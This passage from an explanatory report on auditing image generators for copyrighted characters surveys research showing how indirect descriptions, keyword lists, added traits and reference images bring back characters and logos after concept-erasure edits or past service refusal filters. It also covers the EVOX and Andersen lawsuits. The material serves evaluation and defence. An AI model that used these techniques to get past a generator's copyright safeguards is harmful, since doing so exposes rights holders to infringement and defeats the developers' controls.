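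Haviv and colleagues propose asking whether a generated output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. Persistence across prompts, like a residual rate, measures how often infringement is likely, but it is not part of any of the legal tests above, since a single output can infringe. The question about access is the hardest to answer by experiment because it requires a comparable generator trained without the target, which developers rarely have.

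## Prompts that describe a work without naming it

Some descriptions of Mario that omit his name make a generator draw him far more reliably than others. An auditor who tries only weak descriptions may conclude that an edit removed the character, when those prompts would rarely have produced him even before the edit. Researchers have therefore looked for systematic ways to write indirect prompts and select the ones most likely to produce the character.

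### Finding words that call up a character

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-step method. First, the researchers ask GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to describe a character's appearance in about 60 words without naming it, or to list 50 keywords. (Descriptions can't be much longer because Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens.) Then a program ranks the candidates by how likely they are to make a generator draw the character.

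One ranking orders the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for the character's name, using the generator's own text encoder. A phrase whose vector is close to that of "Mario" will probably affect the generator's output in a similar way. The other main ranking orders the candidates by how many training captions contain both the keyword and the name. If "plumber" often appeared in captions with "Mario", the generator may have learned to draw Mario when prompted with "plumber". He and colleagues counted captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train many generators, and also tried three text-only collections.

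The tests covered 50 characters from 18 studios and mostly used Playground v2.5, an open-weight image generator. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged whether the requested character appeared. Its judgments matched the majority of six human raters on 82.5% of a 200-image sample.

Prompting with a character's name produced about 60% of the characters, and prompting with a 60-word description produced about 48%. The second figure is rough, since descriptions averaged 21 of the 50 characters (42%) in another set of three runs. Among 100 descriptions of each character, those ranked closest to the name produced 24 characters and those ranked furthest from it produced 16.

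Keywords worked surprisingly well. The five that appeared most often with a character's name in LAION captions produced about 20 of the 50 characters, nearly as many as a full description. Lists of 50 keywords produced almost 30, about the same as the names. For Mario, "videogame, plumber" was enough. Misspelled names worked much less well than descriptions, at least with this generator. Changing one random letter produced only 8 characters, and changing three produced one.

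The embedding ranking may have a drawback for testing erasure, which He and colleagues did not study. In the earlier simplified edit, phrases close to the name moved furthest along with it. An edit may therefore best suppress the descriptions that work best on an unedited model. Caption counts don't depend directly on distance from the name, so an auditor would do well to use both rankings.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) published a simpler version of the test the same month in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*. GPT-4 described six characters, with no ranking step, and five people judged whether each image resembled the character. Prompts that named the character almost always produced a likeness, but results for descriptions varied widely between generators and characters.

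| Wang and colleagues, descriptions without names | Spider-Man | Iron Man | Super Mario | Superman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 57.2% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.6% | 93.8% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 93% | 95% | 89% |

Wang and colleagues call these figures infringement rates, but they are rates of evocation, because the raters answered only a question about similarity. The gap between generators is large, although the comparison is not quite fair because the Stable Diffusion models received shorter descriptions and Midjourney produced only 20 images per character. The older Stable Diffusion models common in erasure research often fail to produce the character from a description even before any edit. With a newer generator, there would probably be more for indirect prompts to recover after an edit.

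### Rewriting the request

He et al. also tested defences that work during generation and don't change the generator's weights. In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's request with a more generic one before it reaches the generator. A negative prompt lists things to avoid. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so each denoising step moves away from the things listed.

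When the user typed a character's name, the generator produced about 30 of the 50 characters with no defence and 14 with prompt rewriting. Combining rewriting with a negative prompt containing the character's name and ten keywords reduced this to about 4. The images stayed consistent with the general request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse.

The fall from 30 to 4 applies only to requests that contain the name. When the user typed a description instead, adding the character's name as a negative prompt reduced the count from 21 to about 10. The service must also work out which character the user is describing before it can add the name. He et al. found that a language model could tell descriptions of copyrighted characters from ordinary requests about 95% of the time, so this step seems feasible for well-known characters.

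Rewriting sometimes fails because the rewritten request is itself an indirect prompt. One rewrite of "Mario" described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. Rewrites that failed to stop the model from generating the character contained more of the top LAION keywords on average than those that succeeded.

These experiments give an auditor another source of test prompts, the rewrites that a company's own safety system produces, although the experiments did not involve erasure.

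### Descriptions in deployed generators

Hoag, Modas and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, ran a much larger test at Sony AI in March 2026 on 14 generators, three with open weights and eleven accessed through a company's service. Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 celebrities, logos and characters from comics, cartoons and video games. For each subject, Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote two 30-word descriptions, two 60-word descriptions and two lists of keywords. The other prompts contained the subject's name, sometimes with a description.

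A vision-language model checked the images for recognisable characters, people or logos. On average, it found them for about 50% of prompts with names and 27–28% of indirect prompts. The three kinds of indirect prompt had almost the same rate, so doubling the length of a description raised it very little.

The services refused some requests, and these refusals count as producing nothing recognisable. The 14 generators refused an average of only 7–8% of indirect prompts. The strictest services, Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image, refused about 80% of prompts with names but far fewer indirect ones. The open-weight models, which Hoag and colleagues ran on their own machines, refused nothing.

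On the three strictest services, 15–20% of prompts with names still produced a recognisable result. These services returned images for only about a fifth of such prompts, so most of those images were recognisable. The images were mainly logos, which the services hardly ever refused. An outside auditor cannot switch off a hosted service's filters, so a refusal does not show whether the underlying model could draw the character.

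Some of the automatically written descriptions contained visual errors and clues to the target's identity. One for Apple's logo put the bite on the left of the fruit instead of the right and mentioned a technology company headquartered in California. One for Wonder Woman gave her golden hair instead of black and mentioned her "Amazonian heritage". The errors make the target harder to draw, and the clues identify it without describing how it looks. Hoag and colleagues removed prompts that contained a name or known alias, but a search for names does not catch either problem, so an auditor should read the descriptions before using them.

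The 27–28% also only approximates the rate at which the described target appeared, because the judge recorded any recognisable character, person or logo. A description of one superhero that produced another would count. Famous targets gave recognisable results 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, but the judge may have been better at recognising them. The figures cover one month, and a company can change its filters at any time.

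### Descriptions after erasure

EMMA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, tests edited models with indirect prompts. It covers 206 targets: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 7 kinds of unsafe content and 30 logos. EMMA puts the logos in a copyright category, although trademark law is usually more relevant to them. It has no category for fictional characters.

Wei and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and MACE together with two further methods. Concept Ablation (CA) trains the model to treat the target as something more general, such as a cat as an animal. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains the attention layers to ignore the target. For each target, the edited models received several kinds of prompt:

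- the name in a simple sentence, such as "an image of a cat"
- the name with another word attached to the front, such as "cutecat"
- ten variants, such as synonyms and nicknames (except for celebrities and artistic styles)
- five short descriptions that avoid the name
- five longer versions of those descriptions

ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. For logos, the researchers told it to leave out the brand name and describe only visual features or a recognisable style. They generated 30 images from each prompt and used a separate classifier for each category to check whether the target appeared.

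Wei and colleagues checked the descriptions by asking four native English speakers to match 94 of them to the right target from a list of five. The participants chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, including every logo. However, picking from a list is easier than identifying a brand unaided, and a description that people understand may still not lead the generator to produce the target. The unedited model drew the right logo for only about one in six long descriptions.

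EMMA reports erasing ability, which is the share of images where the target does not appear, or 100% minus the residual rate. For everyday objects, MACE scored 98.6% on names, 90.5% on variants, 76.4% on short descriptions and 70.5% on long ones. Its residual rate was therefore 1.4% on names and 29.5% on long descriptions. UCE scored well below MACE on names, at 82.6%, but slightly above it on long descriptions, at 73.8%. A developer who compared the two methods on names alone would have chosen the one that did worse on long descriptions.

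### Correcting for what the unedited model draws

Erasing ability can look high because a prompt worked poorly even before the edit. MACE scored 97.9% on short descriptions of celebrities, but the unedited model scored 96.0%. The unedited model rarely produced the right face from a description, so the edit had little to remove. Wei and colleagues point this out for celebrities, and the same problem affects their logo results.

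After MACE, logos appeared in 10.2% of images from names and 10.5% of images from long descriptions. These rates look alike and seem to suggest that the edit worked equally well on both. To see how much the edit changed, an auditor can divide each rate by the unedited model's rate for the same prompts:

surviving share = residual rate after erasure / rate in the unedited model

For prompts that used names, the edit cut the share of images containing the logo from 42.7% to 10.2%, a reduction of about three quarters. For long descriptions, the share fell from 15.8% to 10.5%, a reduction of only about a third.

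| MACE in EMMA | Unedited model | After erasure | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Objects: variants | 59.1% | 9.5% | 16% |
| Objects: short description | 70.7% | 23.6% | 33% |
| Objects: long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% |
| Logos: name | 42.7% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Logos: variants | 15.2% | 5.8% | 38% |
| Logos: short description | 20.0% | 13.1% | 66% |
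| Logos: long description | 15.8% | 10.5% | 66% |

The uncorrected rate, 10.5%, is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know how often its customers will see the logo. The surviving share is better for judging whether the edit reached the target or mainly its name. The pattern for both objects and logos is consistent with an edit that mainly reached the name. The simplified edit would also produce this pattern for descriptions that lie some distance from the name.

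A ratio of two small percentages is sensitive to classifier errors, though. Suppose the logo classifier finds a real logo with probability s and reports one that isn't there with probability f. If the true rate is p, the classifier reports a rate of

o = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (o − f) / (s − f)

Dividing the true rate after erasure by the true rate before gives

surviving share = (o_after − f) / (o_before − f)

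Missed logos cancel out if the classifier misses them equally often in both models, but false alarms do not. If the false-alarm rate f were the same for every kind of prompt and every model, it could be no higher than 3.7%, the lowest rate in EMMA's logo results, which was for UCE when the name had a word attached. Setting f to 3.7% gives surviving shares after MACE of 17% for names and 56% for long descriptions, so the gap would remain.

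However, f may well be higher for descriptions, because a prompt that lists a logo's shapes and colours can produce something similar that isn't the logo. If f were 10% for long descriptions, only 0.5 / 5.8, or 9%, would survive, and almost all the logos the classifier found after MACE would be false alarms. Wei and colleagues don't report an error rate for the logo classifier, but their object classifier's agreement with human labels fell from 0.97 on the unedited model to about 0.68 on edited ones. The logo classifier may therefore also behave differently on unedited and edited models, in which case missed logos don't cancel out either.

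The results for CA also suggest some caution. Logos appeared in 17.6% of images from long descriptions after this edit, compared with 15.8% before it, which would mean a surviving share of 111%. The edit probably had little effect on these prompts, and the increase probably came from noise or classifier error rather than from stronger logos. An error of similar size in the MACE results would change the 66% considerably, but only a larger one would reduce it to 24%.

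General damage to the model can also lower the residual rate. After MACE, the model drew randomly chosen logos that were not removal targets from their names 36.9% of the time, down from 43.5%, which is 85% of the original rate. Some of the modest drop for long descriptions may come from this loss rather than from the removal of the target.

Characters show a similar gap between names and indirect phrases, but less survives overall. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 characters by name and with indirect phrases such as "The first mouse character by Walt Disney". The unedited model produced the character for 88.3% of names and 30.1% of phrases. After MACE, the rates were 1.3% and 3.7%, or about 2% and 12% of the unedited rates. After the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, they were 3.3% and 7.7%, or about 4% and 26% of the unedited rates. UCE's residual rates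 were also low, but they are hard to interpret because UCE also reduced the model's success at drawing other characters from about 87% to 1%.

Phrases like these depend on facts about a character instead of its appearance, and an edit could block one kind of prompt but not the other. *EMMA* mostly tests appearance, so an audit needs both kinds. *SHIFT* (2026), a method that suppresses a target by steering the model's internal activity during generation, reports results for three such phrases about Snoopy. It uses CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches a text, in this case the character's name. The score fell from 28.0 to 14.4 for "Snoopy" and from 24.6 to 17.0 for "Charlie Brown's dog", so suppression also worked on the phrase, though less strongly. These scores can't be converted directly into a surviving share, because an image with no trace of Snoopy does not score zero.

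### Keeping only the descriptions that work

Another way to deal with weak prompts is to discard them before testing the edit. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) does this in a benchmark called EraseEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a prompt that hints at the target without naming it, and the unedited generator produces an image from it. If the target doesn't appear, GPT-4o tries again, up to five times. Only prompts that evoke the target are used to test the edited model. For Van Gogh's style, one prompt described a lone oak reaching into a swirling, starry night.

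Selecting only prompts for which the unedited model draws the target avoids the low starting rates in EMMA's logo results, but it can exaggerate how well an edit works. A prompt may be selected because the model happened to draw the target that time. If the prompt normally succeeds in only one image out of five, it will probably do worse on the next attempt even without an edit. To avoid mistaking this drop for erasure, an auditor can select the prompts with one set of images and then measure the unedited model's rate again with a new set.

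Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 erasure methods on 18 targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five images per prompt. Their score for indirect prompts is

M₂ = λ cos(original image, edited image)

where λ is 0 if the automatic checks find the target in the edited model's image and 1 if they do not. The cosine compares numerical summaries of the two images. A high score therefore means that the target has gone and the rest of the picture has stayed much the same.

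| Fuchi and Takagi, indirect prompts (higher is better) | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.302 | 0.579 | 0.473 |
| Artistic styles | 0.178 | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Copyrighted content | 0.460 | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The copyrighted content was Pikachu, Iron Man, Homer Simpson and the Starbucks logo. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that most methods are vulnerable to rephrasing, especially for styles. For direct prompts about styles, the same three methods scored about 0.95 or higher, but that score compares written captions instead of images. Replacing Van Gogh's brushwork changes the whole picture, so the image score would fall even after a perfect edit. The contrast between direct and indirect prompts is therefore partly due to the scoring. Still, scores around 0.2 probably mean that the checks often found the style, because two pictures of the same scene are usually more similar than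 that.

M₂ cannot be converted into a residual rate. A score of 0.46 could mean that the target came back in about half of the images, or that it never came back but the images changed a great deal. An audit could avoid this ambiguity by reporting detections and image similarity separately.

Even a carefully chosen list of descriptions can miss ways around an edit. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that indirect phrases never brought back Mickey Mouse after ESD. Language-model agents recovered him in 20% of images, but they revised their approach after each attempt and could use methods other than rewording.

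## Combinations of traits and reference images

An erased concept can also return when a prompt adds ordinary words to its name, asks for a narrower or broader category, or includes a reference image. Most experiments on such prompts use everyday objects, which a single word such as "car" can identify. People recognise a character by a combination of traits, so the results apply only partly to characters.

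### Adding ordinary adjectives

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object and can add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Since each attribute can also be left out, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". The researchers erased the objects from Stable Diffusion with six methods (ESD, UCE, MACE, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn), generated four images per prompt, and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check whether the object appeared.

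On average, the erased object still appeared in 23–34% of images, compared with 93% before the edit. All 64 prompts name the object, so paraphrasing does not explain why it still appeared. In one example, the edited models no longer drew "a bird" but still drew "a red bird".

With all six methods, the object rarely appeared for prompts semantically close to the erased phrase, but these failures became more common with distance. Saha and colleagues measured distance by counting the adjectives that separate a prompt from the erased phrase, so "small red car" is two steps from "car", and by the cosine similarity of the two phrases' text vectors.

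The simplified edit from earlier suggests a possible reason. Each added adjective tends to lower a phrase's cosine similarity with the erased name, which weakens the edit's effect on that phrase. A word like "wooden" may also carry some information about the car beside it, as "sofa" did about Pikachu. This explanation is plausible, but SEE does not test it.

Saha and colleagues also list objects that are easy to erase (forks, beds and toasters) and hard to erase (cars, couches and teddy bears). After UCE, the easy objects appeared in about 10% of images and the hard ones in about 35%. However, the unedited model drew the easy objects in only 37–38% of images and the hard ones in 95–97%. The easy objects therefore appeared 25–29% as often as before UCE and the hard ones 36% as often, a much smaller gap.

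Adding traits to a prompt can bring it closer to a character, even as the prompt gets longer. A red cap and a moustache make a plumber more like Mario, whereas "red" and "wooden" make a car less typical. An auditor should therefore count how many of the character's own traits a prompt contains, rather than how many words it adds.

### Narrower and broader categories

SEE also groups its objects into 11 broad categories, such as vehicles, animals and food. After erasing a category by name, Saha and colleagues prompted for its members, such as "car" or "red car" after erasing "vehicle". In seven of the 11 categories, members appeared in more than 80% of images even with the most effective method (the paper's introduction gives the number as six). The edits barely changed the rate for vehicles, which was 96% before and 92–95% after. The lowest rates, for kitchen and indoor objects, were 57–66%.

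This is partly a problem with the instruction, which used the word "vehicle" without specifying that it included cars and bicycles. Similarly, erasing "Disney characters" may not remove Mickey Mouse, and erasing "Mickey Mouse" may leave particular versions of him, such as the sorcerer's apprentice.

Listing the narrower concepts helps, but the result also depends on how the developer removes them. Saha and colleagues erased an object's 63 adjective variants either in a single edit or one after another. The models still drew couches and teddy bears after the single edit, but the target appeared much less often after successive edits. The comparison covers only how often the target appeared, and a long series of edits could do more damage to other concepts.

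Wei and colleagues point out that SEE's approach needs a ready-made hierarchy, which everyday objects have. Because characters lack one, an auditor would have to build it, perhaps from studio to franchise to character to costume. A language model could help, as in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), which uses one to group erasure targets under shared broader categories.

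SEE tests only whether narrower terms get around the removal of a broader one. For characters, broader terms matter too, because a generator may respond to a general request with the most famous example. He and colleagues found through a keyword search that "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario. An audit of Mickey Mouse should therefore include "cartoon mouse", although the edited model should still be able to draw other cartoon mice.

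### Synonyms and lookalikes

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested related concepts with a benchmark called EraseBench. It covers objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same category (such as goldfish and guppy) and linked pairs (such as sun and moon). For each erased concept, it separately measures how often the model draws the concept from its name, how often it does so from synonyms, and how often it still draws related concepts that should survive. For "cat", the synonyms include "kitten" and "tabby", and the lookalikes include tigers and cheetahs.

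| Amara and colleagues, ten objects with lookalikes | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target appears from its name | 86.5% | 24.5% | 41.8% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Target appears from synonyms | 90.2% | 50.5% | 68.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 39.1% |
| Lookalikes retained | 85.0% | 65.9% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.3% |

UCE kept almost all the lookalikes, but the target still appeared for about two thirds of the synonym prompts. Receler blocked synonyms best, probably because its training includes prompts designed to defeat the edit. It also lost about a fifth of the lookalikes.

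A developer can try to protect lookalikes by adding them to the preservation list. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added concepts such as tiger and panther to the list one at a time, images of the lookalikes improved but the cat gradually came back. They give example images but no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. The result is consistent with the UCE formula, in which preserving phrases close to the target limits the change that would remove it. Protecting Luigi while erasing Mario might likewise preserve the cap and moustache they share. A developer therefore needs to retest the target after each change to the preservation list.

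### Mario in five kinds of prompt

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tested a character directly. They erased Mario with five methods and generated 1,000 images from prompts at five levels:

- Level 0 contains little more than the name, as in "A photo of Mario".
- Level 1 adds an action, such as fighting.
- Level 2 adds an action with an object.
- Level 3 adds another copyrighted character, such as Princess Peach.
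- Level 4 leaves out Mario's name and describes him.

They then repeated the test after what they call diversified training, which teaches the edit in many contexts. For four of the methods, it minimises

‖ε′(context + target) − ε(context + neutral concept)‖²

where ε′ is the edited model's noise prediction and ε the unedited model's. The context is the same on both sides, so the model should learn to change Mario and leave the fighting alone. UCE works on text vectors instead, so for that method the researchers mixed a tiny amount of related words, such as "plumber", into the vector for "Mario".

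A vision-language model rated each image's resemblance to Mario from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a score out of 100. The table gives the average score before and after diversified training. AP, AGE and ACE are later methods that, like ESD, retrain the image generator's noise predictions.

| Pham and colleagues, resemblance to Mario (0–100) | UCE | ESD | AP | AGE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
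| Level 0: name | 9.6 → 8.4 | 9.8 → 0.5 | 6.1 → 3.3 | 7.4 → 3.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Level 1: action | 1.3 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 10.9 → 4.1 | 0 → 0 |
| Level 2: action and object | 2.5 → 6.1 | 4.4 → 1.9 | 1.6 → 0.6 | 9.6 → 5.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Level 3: another character | 17.3 → 33.1 | 17.9 → 6.0 | 15.1 → 5.1 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Level 4: no name | 77.3 → 84.6 | 48.5 → 59.1 | 38.1 → 33.8 | 15.4 → 9.4 | 1.4 → 5.3 |
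| Average | 21.8 → 26.6 | 16.3 → 13.5 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 11.0 → 6.0 | 0.3 → 1.1 |

The average score can improve even when the score on indirect prompts worsens. ESD's average improved from 16.3 to 13.5, but its score on prompts without the name worsened from 48.5 to 59.1. Diversified training improved the Level 4 score for only two of the five methods, AP and AGE. The recovery-attack table in the paper's main text gives this result only for AP.

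UCE's result may occur because its diversified version also protects the words that it mixes in. The Level 4 description calls Mario a plumber, so protecting "plumber" could leave the model able to generate him, much as protecting tigers brought back the cat.

With UCE, ESD and AP, adding an action to Mario's name lowered the resemblance, whereas adding Princess Peach raised it to 15 or more. At least for this character, extra words do not seem to weaken an edit by themselves, and their effect probably depends on how closely they are associated with him. The results include no scores for the unedited model, however, so some of the differences between levels may have existed before the edit. *Mosaic* (2026) introduces CoME-Bench, a larger set of 28,000 prompts for testing several erased targets in the same image, which includes ten characters.

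An average score of 50 could come from a perfect Mario in half of the images or a doubtful likeness in all of them, so these scores are not residual rates. The Level 4 description also mentions Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, where Mario's games take place. The experiment therefore can't show whether his moustache, cap and overalls would have been enough on their own.

### Measuring what a combination adds

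A factorial test can separate the effects of the traits by trying every combination. Suppose an auditor chooses three of Mickey Mouse's ordinary traits: red shorts, white gloves and yellow shoes. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts, all starting with "a cartoon mouse". To keep the prompts similar in length, the auditor replaces an absent trait with a neutral one, such as green trousers for red shorts. Both models then generate the same number of images from each prompt. The numbers below are invented.

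| Mickey's traits in the prompt | Unedited model | After erasure | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Shorts | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Gloves | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| Shoes | 22% | 6% | 27% |
| Shorts and gloves | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Shorts and shoes | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Gloves and shoes | 46% | 14% | 30% |
| All three | 80% | 48% | 60% |

After erasure, the shorts, gloves and shoes separately add 1, 2 and 5 percentage points to the starting rate of 1%. If the effects simply added up, all three together would produce Mickey in 9% of images. The pairs do slightly better than their single traits predict, by 2, 4 and 6 points, and including these raises the prediction to 21%. The actual rate is 48%, so the full combination adds another 27 points. As a formula,

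extra effect = all three − sum of pairs + sum of singles − none
= 48 − 31 + 11 − 1 = 27

Adding percentages is a crude way to make the prediction, because the sum can exceed 100% and a rate can't. Using odds instead gives 24%, which makes little difference here. The extra effect is calculated from eight measured rates, so it is less certain than any one of them.

The edit removes 70–75% of the Mickeys that the unedited model drew for one or two traits, but only 40% for all three. An auditor who tested the traits separately would have greatly overestimated how well the edit works.

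The judge may cause part of this effect. A mouse in red shorts, white gloves and yellow shoes looks like Mickey even if the generator has only followed the prompt. To check for this, the auditor can look for traits that the prompt did not request, such as round black ears. If they appear much more often when the prompt includes all three traits, the generator is probably supplying the character itself.

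Erasure can also move traits to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" after erasing "couch". The unedited model gave the adjective to the second object in 35% of images, compared with 52–61% for the edited models. A model edited to remove benches turned "a wooden bench and a bird" into a wooden bird. Sizes moved to the second object most often, but this already happened in 55% of the unedited model's images. Colours showed a clearer change, from 20% to 46–50% in the four methods with separate results.

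This experiment did not test characters, but a similar effect could mislead an audit of them. A model edited to remove Mario might give his red cap to another plumber, creating a partial likeness. A model edited to remove Mickey Mouse might spread his shorts and gloves across several mice. A checklist would then find every trait, even though no single mouse combines them in the arrangement that copyright can protect.

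### Supplying a picture

Many image generators accept a picture along with the prompt, so users can edit a photograph or put a particular subject in a new scene. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with two kinds of image-based input. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs. With ordinary text prompts, the target appeared in 15–26% of images after erasure.

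In one image-based test, researchers used a program to learn a new text vector from a reference picture, then used the vector like a word in the prompt. When the program learned the vector using the edited model, the target appeared in about 90% of images for ESD and UCE and 56% for Receler. When it used the unedited model, the rates fell to 41%, 36% and 12%, respectively. The higher rates may partly reflect new learning, because the program adjusts the vector until the edited model can reproduce the picture.

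The other test converts a reference picture into the noise from which generation starts. With no text prompt, the target appeared in more than 92% of images for every method. Naming the target in the prompt lowered the rates, but they stayed above 50%. This pattern fits the avoidance account described earlier, because an empty prompt gives the edits little to redirect.

However, these rates don't measure how much information about the target remains in the model. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the converted picture itself carries information about the target. A model could therefore reproduce the target by reconstructing the picture. Lu and colleagues' completion test has the same problem.

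When a model edited to remove Mickey Mouse reproduces him from a reference picture, it may only be copying the input. An auditor could check this by also giving the model pictures of a new character that it cannot have seen in training. If it reproduces the new character as well as Mickey, the result mostly measures copying. If it does clearly better with Mickey, it has probably retained something about him. The new character should be about as detailed as Mickey, since simple drawings are easier to reconstruct.

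Weng and colleagues also propose a defence called IRECE, which finds the parts of an unfinished image linked to the target and replaces them with fresh noise. In the test without text, it reduced the rates to 35–54%. Like a filter, it leaves the weights unchanged, so an auditor should test the edited model with and without it.

Developers can also use reference images for erasure. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains that earlier image-assisted methods could suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose, and it makes the approach more precise. After such an edit, the retention test should include characters with the target's outline or posture, even if their names and stories are unrelated.

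## Artistic and literary style

Developers often erase artists' styles from image generators, but copyright generally protects only particular works and leaves their style free to use. Van Gogh is the most common target in erasure experiments. He died in 1890, and his paintings are in the public domain. If an edited model still produces his swirling skies, the edit has failed, but the images don't infringe anyone's copyright.

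Style can still matter in a copyright case. The judge in *Steinberg* counted a shared drawing style as part of the expression, although the poster in that case also repeated many details of one magazine cover. An output that imitates an artist's style but copies nothing from any particular work is much harder to challenge under copyright law.

### Why remove a style that nobody owns

Some artists want developers to stop offering their styles, and a developer may agree out of courtesy or to avoid a dispute. Removing a style may also protect an illustrator's income, since a client who can generate a passable picture in the illustrator's style may not hire the illustrator, even if the picture copies no specific drawing. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that courts should distinguish a generator that occasionally copies a work from one whose whole output is statistically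 indistinguishable from the originals. They see the second kind as a market substitute, which would support broader remedies.

Market effects matter in US law mainly through fair use, a defence for some unlicensed uses of protected works. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that giving a photograph a distinct new look did not make the result transformative when both served the same commercial purpose. However, Warhol had worked from a particular photograph, so the case doesn't give anyone rights in a style.

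A developer can also promise in a licence or settlement to remove a style. The wording of the contract then determines what the audit must test. A promise that the model will not respond to an artist's name is much easier to keep than a promise that it will not produce similar work.

The main argument against removing a style is that artists share techniques. EMMA's description of Van Gogh's style includes impasto, which Rembrandt used two centuries earlier. An edit that suppresses impasto removes it for everyone who uses the model. Existing methods do cause this kind of damage. UCE spoiled most neighbouring styles in Moon and colleagues' test, and EMMA also found losses among similar styles. Breaking the link between a name and a style is therefore easier to justify than trying to remove the style itself, although indirect prompts can still evoke the style.

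### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023, a group of artists filed the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. The case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, now has eight named plaintiffs, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, and four defendants: Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

Judge William Orrick dismissed much of the first complaint in October 2023 but allowed the artists to amend it. One claim was that images from DreamUp, DeviantArt's generator, were infringing derivative works. According to the research project Knowing Machines, Orrick required the artists to show substantial similarity for that claim to survive. A general resemblance to an artist's work would not be enough.

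The artists then brought two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, in place of earlier right-of-publicity claims, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The first alleges false endorsement. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists on Discord, and some of the plaintiffs say they were on it. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) describes it as a list of artists whose styles the product could reproduce, and adds that Midjourney's "showcase" site included users' images that incorporated plaintiffs' names. The defence argued that offering a name as a prompt does not suggest that the artist sponsors the product, according to The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI*.

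The other claim concerns trade dress, the look of a product or its packaging when it identifies the maker. The artists argue that their styles identify them in this way and that Midjourney profits when its users imitate those styles. In August 2024, Orrick allowed both claims to proceed. He later denied Midjourney's request to reconsider the trade dress ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration*, 2024). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the rulings do not establish that an artist's style is trade dress.

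The copyright claims also survived. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, Orrick found it plausible that a model is itself an infringing copy of the artists' works, and that distributing it amounts to distributing those works. Both theories require the model to contain the works in some form, and Orrick will consider again whether it does at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial).

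In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists list the use of their works in training as a copyright issue and the imitation of their "distinctive artistic styles" as a trade dress issue. They estimate that the class has millions of members. The defendants oppose a class action because they expect individual issues to outweigh the common ones. That objection seems strong for style, since the public may connect one artist's look with its maker and not another's. A court could more easily decide for the whole class whether a company copied a set of files for training.

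A September 2026 order in the case scheduled the hearing on class certification and summary judgment for 29 September 2027 but did not set a trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and the Lanham Act claims continue only against Midjourney.

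Defendants have made a related argument in a newer suit by EVOX Productions, which owns about 104,000 car photographs. In motions to dismiss filed in October 2026, they say that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). An audit could help test an argument like this by checking whether the outputs repeat a particular photograph's choices, such as framing and lighting, or only the general appearance of a studio car picture.

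### Measuring the style of a picture

The simplest automatic test of style is a classifier trained on labelled paintings. It assigns each image a probability for every artist on a fixed list, so it may label a picture "Monet" only because no other artist on the list fits better. It can also learn an artist's subjects instead of the style. If most of the Monet training pictures show water lilies, a photograph of a pond may score highly as a Monet.

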